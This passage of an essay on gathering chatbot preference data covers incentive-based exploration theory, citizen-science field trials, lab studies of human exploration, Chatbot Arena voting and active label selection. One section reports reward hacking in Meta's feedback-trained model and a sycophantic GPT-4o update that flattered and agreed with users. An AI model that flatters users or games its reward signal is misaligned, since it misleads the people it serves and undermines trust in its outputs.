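So far a payment of 0.1 has been worth 0.1 units of quality to everyone. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) extends the model to people who trade quality for money at different rates. Its example is a professional photographer, who may be much less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera at a discount. If a unit of money is worth *r* units of quality to a user, that user needs a payment of (*x* − *y*)/*r*.

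Suppose half of a chatbot's users would accept $0.20 to put up with an expected loss of 0.1, while the other half want $1 because they need the answer for their work. The collector can buy a hundred tries for about $20 by offering slightly more than $0.20 each, but they will all come from the first group. To get tries from both groups at a single price, it has to pay everyone $1, or $100 for a hundred tries. If it could tell the groups apart, it could buy fifty tries from each for a total of $60.

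Han and colleagues prove that more informative signals about how a user values money never worsen the best guarantee the collector can achieve. They were concerned with cost, but with preference data, a low offer may also affect whose opinions are collected. The users who accept it may be the ones who care least about the quality of the response, so a collector should at least record who refuses.

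For payment to work, the collector must also see which arm the user picked. Han and colleagues show that a collector who sees only the resulting reward cannot get people to pick the optimal arms. A chatbot's logs seem to meet this condition because they show which style the user received, but they don't show whether the user read the response. A user could take the money, ignore the response and ask for another in the familiar style. The collector would then learn nothing from the logged try, and any rating the user left would be a guess.

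Paying users may not be cheaper than assigning responses to paid raters. At the Community Alignment rates, two minutes of a rater's time costs about $0.93 to $3. The advantage of paying users is that they judge responses to questions they actually have.

### When users go by average ratings

Real users may have no prior and look only at the ratings. Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, assume that each user picks the arm whose average rating so far plus payment is highest. To get a user to try another arm, the collector has to pay the difference between that arm's average and the best average.

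The payment therefore depends on how an arm has done so far, which may mislead. Wang and Huang describe two arms with true values of 0.9 and 0.1 whose first twenty observations average 0.1 and 0.9. Users then pick the bad arm without being paid and lose 0.8 in expected reward, while the collector would have to pay 0.8 to get someone to try the good one. The collector therefore has to track payments and lost reward separately.

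Wang and Huang prove that the payments and the lost reward can both stay small. If an algorithm's lost reward grows more slowly than every power of the number of users, *T*, its total payments must, in some problems, grow at least as fast as the logarithm of *T*. Three standard algorithms, two of them slightly modified, achieve this logarithmic rate for both quantities. One of them, UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is √(2 ln *t*/*n*) for an arm that has had *n* tries by round *t*, so it is larger for arms with fewer tries. The collector never pays more than the bonus of the arm UCB picks. It pays nothing when that arm already has the most tries, because that arm has the smallest bonus and UCB picks it only if it also has the best average.

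For two arms whose true averages differ by Δ, the total payment under UCB is at most

16 ln(*T*)/Δ + 4π²/3

If 70% of users approve of one style and 50% approve of the other, Δ is 0.2 and the limit is about 570 units for a thousand users and 1,120 for a million. The limit for a thousand users is useless as a forecast, since it allows more than half a unit per user, but it only roughly doubles when there are a thousand times as many users. In Wang and Huang's experiments, a modified version of Thompson sampling performed better than UCB.

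They assume the collector can buy the first try of each arm at a constant cost, since users have no average to go by until then. Their bounds therefore describe the cost of exploring after each arm has been tried once. A collector that needs only a fixed amount of data can stop paying earlier.

Some users will explore without being paid. *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) assumes that every arm is the favourite of at least a share *p* of users. If the number of different tastes is limited, the expected total payment does not grow with *T*, because people with different tastes try different arms anyway. It does grow with the number of arms and with 1/*p*, so a style that appeals to one user in a thousand remains expensive. People who use a service repeatedly also explore a little for their own benefit. In *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration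 from Decentralized Learning Agents*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that these free tries reduce what the collector has to pay, and that a larger population reduces it further. Free tries are unlikely to replace payment altogether, since Banihashem and colleagues showed that a group of such people typically still explores too little.

### Paying only for the initial data

When options share features, the known bounds on payment are higher. Sellke cites two earlier works in which a total payment of roughly the square root of *T* was enough to sustain exploration. That is about 1,000 units for a million users, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Sellke notes that his own theorem implies a total that does not grow with *T*, because Thompson sampling is BIC once the collector has enough well-spread initial data. The collector could buy those data and pay nothing afterwards.

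However, users see different information in the two settings. In the earlier works, they see all the results and go by averages, so the collector has to pay each time it wants someone to try an option that looks worse. In Sellke's model, users see only their own recommendation, and they follow it because it is usually based on good evidence. The saving comes largely from keeping the results private. Sellke also assumes that users share a known prior of a particular shape, reason perfectly about it and trust the collector to follow its algorithm.

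A fixed total can still be large. Ignoring constants again, the theorem requires about 10,000 ratings for ten features. At 0.1 units each, they would cost 1,000 units, the same as the square-root bound for a million users. On these rough figures, buying only the initial data would cost less for a service with many millions of users or a collector interested in very few features.

### When payment changes the rating

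All of these calculations assume that a paid user reports the same opinion as an unpaid one. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, cite evidence that coupons and cash rewards often inflate reported satisfaction. They call this reward drift and model it as

reported rating = true reward + drift(payment)

The drift is zero when there is no payment, never falls as the payment rises, and increases at no more than a fixed rate.

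Suppose 70% of users approve of the familiar style and 50% approve of the unfamiliar one, and every 0.1 of payment raises a user's average rating by 0.05. The collector pays the difference between the two styles' average ratings, so it starts by paying about 0.2, and users rate the unfamiliar style at about 0.6. As that style's average rises, the collector pays less and the drift shrinks. If the collector keeps paying users to try the unfamiliar style, its average settles at about 0.57, with a payment of 0.13 and a drift of 0.07. The collector still ranks the two styles correctly but underestimates the difference between them by a third.

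Earlier work had found that, with a fixed number of arms, lost reward still grows only logarithmically despite drift. Chakraborty and colleagues deal with infinitely many arms, such as every possible setting of warmth and length. They assume that similar arms have similar quality. Their algorithm covers the space with a grid, runs UCB on the grid points and pays users the difference in average ratings. Both the lost reward and the total payment then grow no faster than about

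*T* to the power (*d* + 1)/(*d* + 2)

where *d* is the number of dimensions. For a million users, leaving out constants that depend on the size of the drift, this gives 10,000 units with one dimension, about 32,000 with two and about 316,000 with ten. The average payment per user falls towards zero in every case as *T* grows, but with ten dimensions it falls so slowly that a collector would need to reduce the number of features first.

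The theorem guarantees that the collector can still find good arms cheaply despite drift, but not that the ratings will be accurate, which a reward model needs. Comparisons may help. If a user sees two responses and receives the same payment whichever they prefer, any general goodwill from being paid should raise both ratings equally and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The collector could also offer randomly chosen amounts for the same style and check whether ratings rise with the payment. These precautions do not come from the paper, and neither would show whether paid users read less carefully.

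### Paying birdwatchers to go somewhere else

The best field evidence on buying missing data comes from birdwatching. eBird, a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, collects volunteers' checklists of the birds they have seen, which scientists use to map where each species lives. Volunteers choose where to go, so most checklists come from places near towns and cities. *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* (Steele, 2015), a Cornell University article, likens birdwatchers who return to reliable sites to crowdworkers who stick to familiar tasks and miss the ones that researchers care about more.

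*Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, by Xue, Davies and colleagues, reports on eBird's Avicaching scheme, which rewarded volunteers for going to under-visited places. The scheme began in March 2015 in Tompkins and Cortland counties in New York State. The organisers picked publicly accessible locations from which eBird had never received a checklist, mostly in poorly covered farmland and forest. Volunteers earned points for every checklist they submitted there. The points marked a contribution to science and also counted towards a lottery for prizes such as binoculars.

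The organisers changed the points every week. To set them, the researchers built a model of how volunteers respond to rewards. It started from where each person had gone at the same time of year in the past, then estimated what share of their visits would move from one location to another, given the points on offer, the distance, the habitat, the expected number of species and other features. The researchers fitted the model to the responses from the first few weeks, then used it to find the points that would spread visits most evenly over the 116 locations in the two counties, 50 of which carried rewards. On held-out data, the model's error was 0.26, compared with 0.36 for a forecast that everyone would go where they usually went.

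Between 15 June and 15 September 2015, volunteers submitted 2,522 checklists in the two counties, 482 (19.1%) of them from the rewarded locations. Cortland, the less visited county, received 202 checklists, compared with 87 in the same months of 2013 and 2014 combined. A measure of how unevenly visits were spread fell to 0.013, from 0.017 in both earlier years.

Xue and colleagues also tested whether the extra data improved the maps. They modelled where four species occur using only Cortland checklists from spring 2015, with and without those from the rewarded locations. The table gives each model's log loss, a measure of error for predicted probabilities.

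| Species | Without the rewarded locations | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Ovenbird | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Wood Thrush | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| White-throated Sparrow | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| House Finch | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The models improved most for the Ovenbird and the Wood Thrush, which live in forests, where eBird had few checklists. The House Finch is common around houses, so volunteers had already recorded it well. One would expect this pattern if the new data filled a gap.

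The trial had no randomly chosen control group, and the number of checklists alone does not show how many visits volunteers moved from other places and how many were additional. The models that included the rewarded locations also had more data in total, so a stricter test would have compared them with models given the same number of extra checklists from the usual places. Still, the rewarded locations had no earlier checklists, and it is hard to see what besides the rewards would have sent so many people there in one summer. eBird used the scheme again in 2016 to study a narrower gap, the difference between forest birds recorded near roads and those recorded farther away.

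### Do rewards drive out volunteers' own motives?

Psychologists and economists have long worried that payment can weaken the motives people already have. Someone who enjoys contributing may enjoy it less once it feels like a job, and may stop contributing when the payments end. Xue and colleagues avoided dramatic changes in the rewards because they could not risk alienating eBird's volunteers.

*Explicit incentives increase citizen science recordings* (Diekert, Munzinger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a prize makes volunteers do less. For about a month from December 2020, the German platform naturgucker.de entered every recorded sighting of a plant or animal in a draw for prizes that included binoculars worth about €1,800. The study compared naturgucker.de's records with those of iNaturalist, a similar platform that held no such draw.

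The gap between the platforms widened by 15%, from 8.67 to 9.95 records per day around each weather station. In a separate analysis of naturgucker.de alone, the increase was about 10% in places and on days with at least one record. The increase faded gradually after the draw ended, but the number of records did not drop below its earlier level in the following weeks, as it might have if the prize had damaged volunteers' motivation. The prizes were worth about €3,000 in total, or roughly 39 cents per additional record.

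Only the most active tenth of volunteers recorded more, and they already supplied more than 85% of the records. The number of species recorded fell by about 10% relative to iNaturalist. Possible duplicates more than doubled, but they started from so few that they explain little of the increase.

The prize therefore produced more data but with less variety, whereas Avicaching rewarded people for filling specific gaps and some of those gaps were filled. This is a reason to pay raters for judging the kinds of response missing from the preference data, because a general bonus for every judgement may mostly produce more of what the collector already has. It would also be worth checking whether the raters who accept the offer were already contributing the most.

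Neither study settles the question of crowding out. Both used points or prize draws, which volunteers may see as part of the fun. A fixed cash payment might affect them differently. Diekert and colleagues also followed volunteers for only seven weeks after the draw. Crowding out is mainly a concern for unpaid raters, such as the voters on *Chatbot Arena*, since paid raters already work for money.

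### How far birdwatching resembles rating text

Someone choosing where to watch birds is much like a user choosing a style of response. Both prefer the option that has served them well, which leaves systematic gaps in the data. The organiser can see what they chose and reward a different choice. The species models also suggest that a modest amount of data from neglected areas can be very valuable, as Zhang and colleagues found when they added diverse responses to training data.

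But a birdwatcher who visits a dull field may lose a morning, while a user who gets an unhelpful answer can ask for another within seconds. So a smaller payment should be enough to get a user to try a different response, but it is also easier for the user to fake trying it.

A checklist also describes something outside the person who wrote it. If an Ovenbird is singing in a wood, equally skilled visitors should record it whether or not they are paid. A preference has no such independent fact behind it, so payment can change the judgement itself, as the work on reward drift assumes, as well as whose judgement the collector receives. Avicaching only had to get somebody to the right place, but a collector of preference data may also need the right person, such as a grieving user who wants religious consolation. That person may be among the least willing to try an unfamiliar response for a small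 reward.

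## Compare how people behave with what the theory assumes

The theory of incentivised exploration assumes that people consider only their present choice, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, follow advice whenever it benefits them, and care how good the response is. Psychologists and economists have tested most of these assumptions in the laboratory, usually with games in which participants earn points worth money. The participants were not rating a chatbot's responses, so the results are only a rough guide to what users would do.

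### People explore more when they will choose again

Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon task in 2014 to find out whether people explore for their own later benefit. Krueger, Wilson and Cohen (2017), in *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, ran a version with 39 people from the Princeton area. In each game, a participant plays two slot machines whose average payouts differ by between 4 and 30 points. The computer dictates the first four plays, and may assign one play to one machine and three to the other. The participant then makes either one or six free choices.

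Someone with six choices left in a game can use what they learn from the first one, but someone with only one choice left cannot, as *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains. If a person picks the less familiar machine on their only choice, they are not doing so to learn about it. They may like uncertainty, or they may have made a mistake. Comparing the two kinds of game separates exploration from a liking for uncertainty and from mistakes.

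Krueger and colleagues analysed the 34 participants who did better than chance. On the first free choice, they picked the less familiar machine more often when six choices remained than when only one did (F = 9.67, p = 0.004). Psychologists call this directed exploration. When participants had played each machine twice, they also picked the worse one more often if they had six choices left (F = 56.72, p < 10⁻⁸), which is called random exploration.

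*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* found that, in a similar task, participants with more choices still to make picked the best-looking option less often and favoured options they knew less about. Both effects were large, at about 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* found the same pattern.

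So people are not short-sighted by nature, but the theory's agent is in the position of a participant with one choice left. A regular chatbot user is closer to having six, because they can ask for an unfamiliar style again if it turns out well. The model that Krueger and colleagues fitted to their data treats this as a bonus:

value of an option = average reward so far + information bonus + random noise

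In the two-style example, a user who values learning about the unfamiliar style at 0.04 needs a payment of just over 0.06 instead of just over 0.1. That value varies between people and does not include the benefit to other users. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* links directed exploration to how much people discount later rewards.

Random choices help the collector too. In the theory, users never try a style that looks worse. But if 2% of users pick it out of curiosity or by mistake, a million users provide 20,000 tries. Styles with no data may therefore be rarer than the theory predicts, at least among styles that users can find in a menu.

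Offering many unfamiliar styles at once could discourage raters from exploring. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* studied 194 people who explored a simulated environment to learn about it. They generally picked the less familiar option, but when they knew little about either option, they preferred the more familiar one. This is a reason to introduce new styles one at a time.

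What people lose by failing also matters. *Nudging innovation* describes a laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso (2013), in which participants innovated more when they were paid for later success and not penalised for early failure. A chatbot could similarly reduce what people lose by trying an unfamiliar response if it promised to give the usual one straight afterwards should the new one disappoint.

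### People handle simple persuasion well

The collector's advice is a case of what economists call Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a rule for its messages to a receiver. Quyen Nguyen ran one of the first laboratory tests. The sender put coloured cards into coloured envelopes on a computer, which drew one envelope at random. The receiver saw the colour of the envelope and guessed the colour of the card. Lu (2017) reports in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"* that receivers made the best possible guess more than 90% of the time.

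The rule in that game is easy to picture, unlike a bandit algorithm. Commitment also seems harder to grasp than cards in envelopes. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) found that participants reacted to commitment in the direction theory predicts, but not all by the predicted amount. Some senders behaved as if they had overlooked it, telling receivers too much when the information was verifiable and too little when it was not. Because senders made this mistake, not receivers, it is only indirect evidence about how well users would understand a collector's promise.

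It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses earlier experiments on belief updating and recommends caution in using choices between two options to estimate how many people follow the rule, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice. A chatbot's logs have the same weakness, since a user who accepts a suggestion may have worked out what it implies or may just be going along with it. The collector could ask a sample of users, before and after the suggestion, how good they expect each style to be.

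People can respond differently to two messages that carry the same information. Andrew Schotter, an economist at New York University, and his co-authors gave participants either a predecessor's advice or the predecessor's action, which were equally informative in theory. Participants were more willing to follow the advice than to copy the action. This is a reason for a chatbot to say "try this style" rather than "the last user picked this style".

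### Advice shifts choices gradually

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) ran the experiment closest to a test of incentivised exploration, reported in *For the 'Greater Good'*. They recruited 2,600 people online and put them in groups of four. Each person chose between option A, worth 300 points for certain, and option B, whose value to them was uncertain. Only two members of a group could have each option. In one treatment, a computer used everyone's values to recommend an option to each person that would maximise the group's total, and participants knew this was the aim.

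Each participant faced two situations. In the first, B was worth 100, 300 or 500 points, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, so it averaged 300 points, the same as A. In the second, each of B's possible values was 100 points lower. The computer recommended B to the two people who would get the most from it, so a recommendation of B raised its expected value by about 74 points, and a recommendation of A lowered it by the same amount. In the first situation, everybody should follow the advice. In the second, someone advised to take B should still refuse, because B is worth only about 274 points to them, less than A.

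The table shows what 943 people did with the advice and what 271 others chose without it. The expected gains are calculated from the design.

| Situation and advice | Expected gain from following, in points | Predicted share who follow | Actual share who followed | Share who chose that option without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on average, advised to take A | 74 | 100% | 80% | 66% |
| Equal on average, advised to take B | 74 | 100% | 69% | 34% |
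| B worse on average, advised to take A | 174 | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| B worse on average, advised to take B | −26 | 0% | 38% | 14% |

In theory, everyone refuses the advice until it becomes worth following, and then everyone accepts it. In the experiment, the share who followed it rose gradually as the gain from following it grew. Recommending B also raised the share who chose it from 14% to 38% when A was still the better choice, although the theory predicts that the recommendation would have no effect in that case.

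If users respond like this to the best advice in the two-style example, the chance that the second user tries the unfamiliar style falls from just under 0.75 to about 0.56 with the acceptance rates from the first situation, and to about 0.30 with those from the second. The best advice falls between the two situations because it leaves users almost indifferent. It might therefore do no better than telling users the truth, which in theory gives a chance of 0.5.

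Dasgupta and colleagues attribute much of the unexpected behaviour to misunderstanding. About 63% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong, and on a separate question about updating beliefs, the average answer missed the correct 60% by 13 percentage points. But misunderstanding can't explain all of it, because even among participants who understood the instructions, only 85% took A in the situation where everyone should have. Among those who didn't understand, 77% did. Very few participants said they were trying to help the group.

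A collector could exploit this by recommending unfamiliar styles more often than rational users would accept. The extra data would come partly from people who had misunderstood the advice, and regular users might stop trusting the recommendations once they noticed how often they were disappointed.

The groups did about as well when participants learned their own value for B. They earned 93.2% of the maximum possible total with advice and 93.9% with full information, although theory predicted 100% with advice. The computer in this experiment already knew how good the options were, so the result doesn't show that openness, such as the genuine ratings that Immorlica and colleagues would show to users, works as well when nobody knows yet. In that case, full disclosure can prevent people from ever finding out.

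Dasgupta and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ziegler in which private messages to individuals were designed to work better than public ones but did not, because people followed them less often. This was partly because people disliked complexity and being treated differently from others. Hidden exploration depends on treating users differently, so the collector would do well to keep the explanation short. In another experiment that Dasgupta and colleagues cite, participants chose the right strategy most often when they received no advice.

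No experiment seems to have tested the whole scheme, in which one person's result shapes the advice given to the next person. Participants in Dasgupta and colleagues' study made each choice once and received no feedback between choices.

### An adviser that keeps changing its mind

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, tested repeated advice on 600 people, of whom they analysed 587. A task consisted of 70 choices among ten boxes, each with its own average payout. Participants first did three tasks alone, then three more with or without advice from an algorithm. The algorithm recommended the box with the highest score, where

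score = estimated average + φ × uncertainty about that average

A larger φ makes the algorithm explore more. The researchers chose values that would all perform about equally well if the algorithm played alone. The table gives the averages for the second set of tasks.

| Adviser | φ | Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 | Switches between boxes | Points per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.3 | 58.9 |
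| Exploitative | 0.4 | 57.2 | 14.6 | 60.4 |
| Balanced | 1.4 | 54.2 | 16.7 | 60.8 |
| Explorative | 3.3 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 60.0 |

Participants took the exploitative adviser's choice about 82% of the time and the explorative adviser's only half the time. Compared with no advice, the explorative adviser increased the number of switches per task by less than four, which was not statistically significant, while the exploitative adviser reduced it by almost eight. So it was easier to talk people out of exploring than into it, even though the benefits of exploring would have gone to them.

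Counting how often participants' choices match the advice overstates how much they follow it, because an exploitative adviser often recommends what the participant would have picked anyway. Bao and colleagues suspect that people also take consistency as a sign of expertise. An adviser's consistency predicted matches much better than its similarity to the participant did. This is partly automatic, since a participant who stays with one box will often disagree with an adviser that keeps switching.

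In the theory, each person receives one recommendation and never sees the adviser's recommendations change. A regular chatbot user could see dozens, so it seems wise to spread exploratory ones thinly over many users. At the cautious rate of one in thirty conversations, someone who starts thirty a month would receive about one exploratory recommendation a month.

### Who votes on Chatbot Arena

Participants in these experiments care about the quality of their choices because the researchers pay them by the point. People who judge chatbots without pay have other reasons to care. On *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor asks a question and gets answers from two models selected by the platform. The visitor can vote for one answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and only then sees the models' names. By January 2024 the platform had more than 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, an average of fewer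 than three each.

Visitors cannot pick the models, so they cannot avoid an unfamiliar one, but they decide whether to come, what to ask and whether to vote. The platform's founders expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Such people may care more about comparing answers than about using them. That would make them willing to explore, but their votes, however many, would be a poor substitute for those of someone who needs help with a bereavement.

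The platform's own decisions also affect the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google's and OpenAI's models each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received about 30%. It also found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 10 points if the standard error is 5 points.

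Votes can also fail to fit any single ranking. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) found a cycle in Chatbot Arena's votes on a task involving images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. They report that such cycles are common in real preference data, although every dataset they tested had one model that beat all the others.

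Differences in taste alone can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three equally large groups of voters. The first ranks the models A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives each model one score, so its best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair. Voters would appear indifferent even though they all have clear preferences. A cycle can also arise because different people voted on different pairs, or by chance when the margins are small. Recording who cast each vote would help to tell these explanations apart.

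### Thumbs, hearts and side-by-side prompts

Chat products collect judgements during ordinary use. ChatGPT lets users mark a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better. Users decide when to give a thumbs rating, and they usually rate a response the model would have given anyway. For side-by-side comparisons, the company chooses when to ask and which two responses to show, so it can show users an unfamiliar style they didn't request, though they can still ignore the question.

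Voluntary ratings can give a badly wrong impression of a style, however many of them there are. Suppose that 70% of users like the unfamiliar style, but that satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time and dissatisfied ones 3% of the time. The share of ratings that are positive is then

(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03) = 0.44

A style that most users like appears unpopular. If users rate every style at these same rates, the ranking is still correct. But suppose only half of users like the familiar style, and users are so used to it that the satisfied and the dissatisfied both rate it 1% of the time. Then half of its ratings are positive, and it appears better than the style most users like.

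Meta trained a language model on this kind of signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). The researchers built a reward model to predict whether a user would give a response a "love" reaction, then trained the language model on that prediction along with measures of helpfulness and safety. In a live test, love reactions rose by 28%. The researchers also found reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers, and had to balance the objectives carefully.

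A 28% increase in love reactions can still involve very few people. If one response in a thousand received a love reaction before the change, the number per 100,000 responses would rise from 100 to 128. The users who received the other 99,872 responses might like the new model more, less or just as much.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

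Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update in a comparative test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Since the update combined several changes, we can't tell from this episode how much harm the ratings would have done alone.

Trying more kinds of response would not necessarily have prevented this, and ratings from a perfectly representative group would not have either if most people enjoy flattery at the moment they rate it. The theory assumes that the collector wants to maximise the reward people report, which probably wasn't the case here.

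### Three failures that look alike

There are at least three possible reasons why a style gets very few positive ratings. Users may be unwilling to try it, they may try it without rating it, or the people who rate it may differ from everyone else. All three leave the reward model with poor evidence, but they need different remedies, so a collector who assumes the first and starts paying users to try the style may be using the wrong one.

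Counting the ratings cannot separate the first two, because

ratings of a style = conversations × share that use the style × share of those that get a rating

Suppose there are 100,000 conversations. The collector gets 10 ratings if 0.1% of the conversations use the unfamiliar style and 10% of those are rated, or if 10% use it and 0.1% of those are rated. In the first case, only 100 people have tried the style, so paying for more tries makes sense. In the second, 10,000 have already tried it, and the collector just needs to ask some of them what they thought.

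To tell these cases apart, the collector has to log the style of every response, including those that nobody rates. It also helps to record whether the user stayed long enough to read the response, since someone who sees it for two seconds has hardly tried it.

The third failure is harder to detect because the logs may still show plenty of tries and ratings. The collector can compare the people who rate with everyone who saw the style, by language, by how often they use the chatbot and by what they were asking about. Even if these match, the two groups may differ in satisfaction, which the log does not record. A better check is to pay a random sample of users who have already seen the style to rate it, and compare their ratings with the voluntary ones.

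The collector should pay people for answering, whatever their answer is, and has to get enough of them to reply. Suppose 60% of those invited reply, and 70% of them approve of the style. The collector doesn't know what the 40% who didn't reply think, so true approval could be anywhere from 42% (0.6 × 0.7, if none of them approve) to 82% (0.42 + 0.4, if all of them do). If only 1% of users leave a rating and 70% of those approve, the range is 0.7% to 99.7%. A few hundred answers from a random sample with a high response rate can therefore be more useful than a million voluntary ones.

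Weighting can correct some of the imbalance. If frequent users make up 10% of those who saw a style but half of those who rated it, the collector can give each of their ratings less weight. This works only if, within each group, the people who rate hold similar opinions to those who don't. Weighting also can't recover the opinions of a group that left no ratings.

| What went wrong | What the collector should measure | What it would find | Likely remedy | Does the theory of incentivised exploration address it? |
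|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries the style | How many conversations use each style | Few or no tries | Advise, pay or assign people to try it | Yes, this is its main subject |
| People try it but don't rate it | Ratings divided by tries, for each style | Many tries, few ratings | Ask or pay for a rating after the try | No, it usually assumes that the collector sees every result |
| An unrepresentative group rates it | Ratings from randomly invited users compared with voluntary ones | The two sets disagree | Recruit the missing people, or reweight | Only in part |

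The last column is an inference from the models' assumptions. In the standard model, as Slivkins describes it, the collector observes the reward from every choice. Banihashem and colleagues likewise assume that later people can see every earlier reward. They contrast this with older research on social learning, in which each person has private information and later people see only what the others chose. Learning fails there because people's private information doesn't reach those who choose later, and a planner who had everybody's information would have no need to explore. Users who try a style but don't rate it create much the same problem, since they already have the knowledge and the collector only has to gather it.

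Models with different types of people, such as Li and Slivkins's and Immorlica and colleagues', come closest to covering the third failure. But both assume that everyone who takes part provides a result, so they leave out the user who tries the unfamiliar style, dislikes it and closes the window without providing one.

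## Choose which responses to spend labels on

A collector that picks the responses and pays raters to judge them doesn't have to persuade anyone to try them, but it does have to decide which pairs are worth paying for, because a language model can write far more responses than people can judge. The easiest method, which most of the pipelines described earlier used, is to sample two responses from the current model and ask which is better.

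### Why the current model's own samples leave gaps

If a model writes a certain kind of response with probability *p*, a random pair of its responses contains exactly one of that kind with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Among 10,000 labelled pairs, there will be about 20 such comparisons if *p* is one in a thousand, and probably none if *p* is one in a million.

Theorists discuss this under the name of coverage, which is how well the responses sampled from one model represent those that a better model would write. If β is the strength of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting point, the ideal tuned model satisfies

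new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

If one kind of response has a reward 1 higher than everything else and β is 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000. A kind that the starting model writes once in 22,000 responses should then make up about half of the ideal model's responses, but 5,000 random pairs would probably not contain an example of it.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, cite earlier proofs that in the worst case any learner needs roughly as many samples as the coverage factor. They show that the error then shrinks much faster if the collector retrains the model after each batch and samples the next batch from the new version. With retraining, the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows as ln(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² if every pair comes from the starting model. For an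 error of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 5 labels instead of 10,000, each multiplied by the coverage factor. Retraining helps because each new model produces good responses more often, which makes the next batch more informative. But the first batch still has to be large enough to contain some good responses.

Kim and colleagues also describe a way to avoid this dependence on coverage. Before training, the collector works out which responses would best cover all the features, much as in Sellke's condition on the initial data. Two rounds of labelling are then enough. The method requires a known list of features and the ability to produce any response on demand.

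A reward model trained on the same pairs has the same gaps. It scores every response, and the score doesn't show whether it is based on a thousand judgements or none. Training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores, including mistakenly high ones. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models against a weak reward model. The tuned models often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that reward model, but their accuracy on standard tests could fall by more than 10 percentage points.

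### Let several reward models disagree

One way to find the gaps is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. Their predictions will tend to agree where the data are enough to determine which response raters prefer, and may differ elsewhere. Here are three invented reward models, each predicting the probability that raters will prefer the first response in a pair.

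| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed answer and a vague one | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| Two answers that differ by one word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Religious and secular consolation | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

The collector should spend its next label on the last pair. The outcome of the middle pair is also uncertain, but the models all predict an even split, so another label there would change them very little.

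*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, turns this into a loop that repeats for every batch of 64 prompts:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small reward models predicts the winner of every pair.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm picks the pair whose predictions have the largest variance and asks for a choice.
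4. The reward models learn from the 64 choices.
5. The language model trains on the scores of a separate main reward model, which has learned from the same choices, and then writes the next batch.

The ensemble's members are small networks that share one large language model, so together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. In one example, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The members' predictions differed least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

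Because all 100 members share a language model, they may also make the same mistakes, and so agree even when they are wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, suggests that most earlier work could have done better, especially by starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards.

### How many labels this has saved

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested an earlier version with Gemini Nano, a small language model. They compared four rules:

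- Passive sampling takes two random responses from the model.
- Boltzmann exploration generates 100 candidates and favours those with a high score from a single reward model.
- Infomax picks the pair with the largest variance, as in the loop above.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward model at random from an ensemble of ten and takes its favourite response, then draws again until it gets a different favourite.

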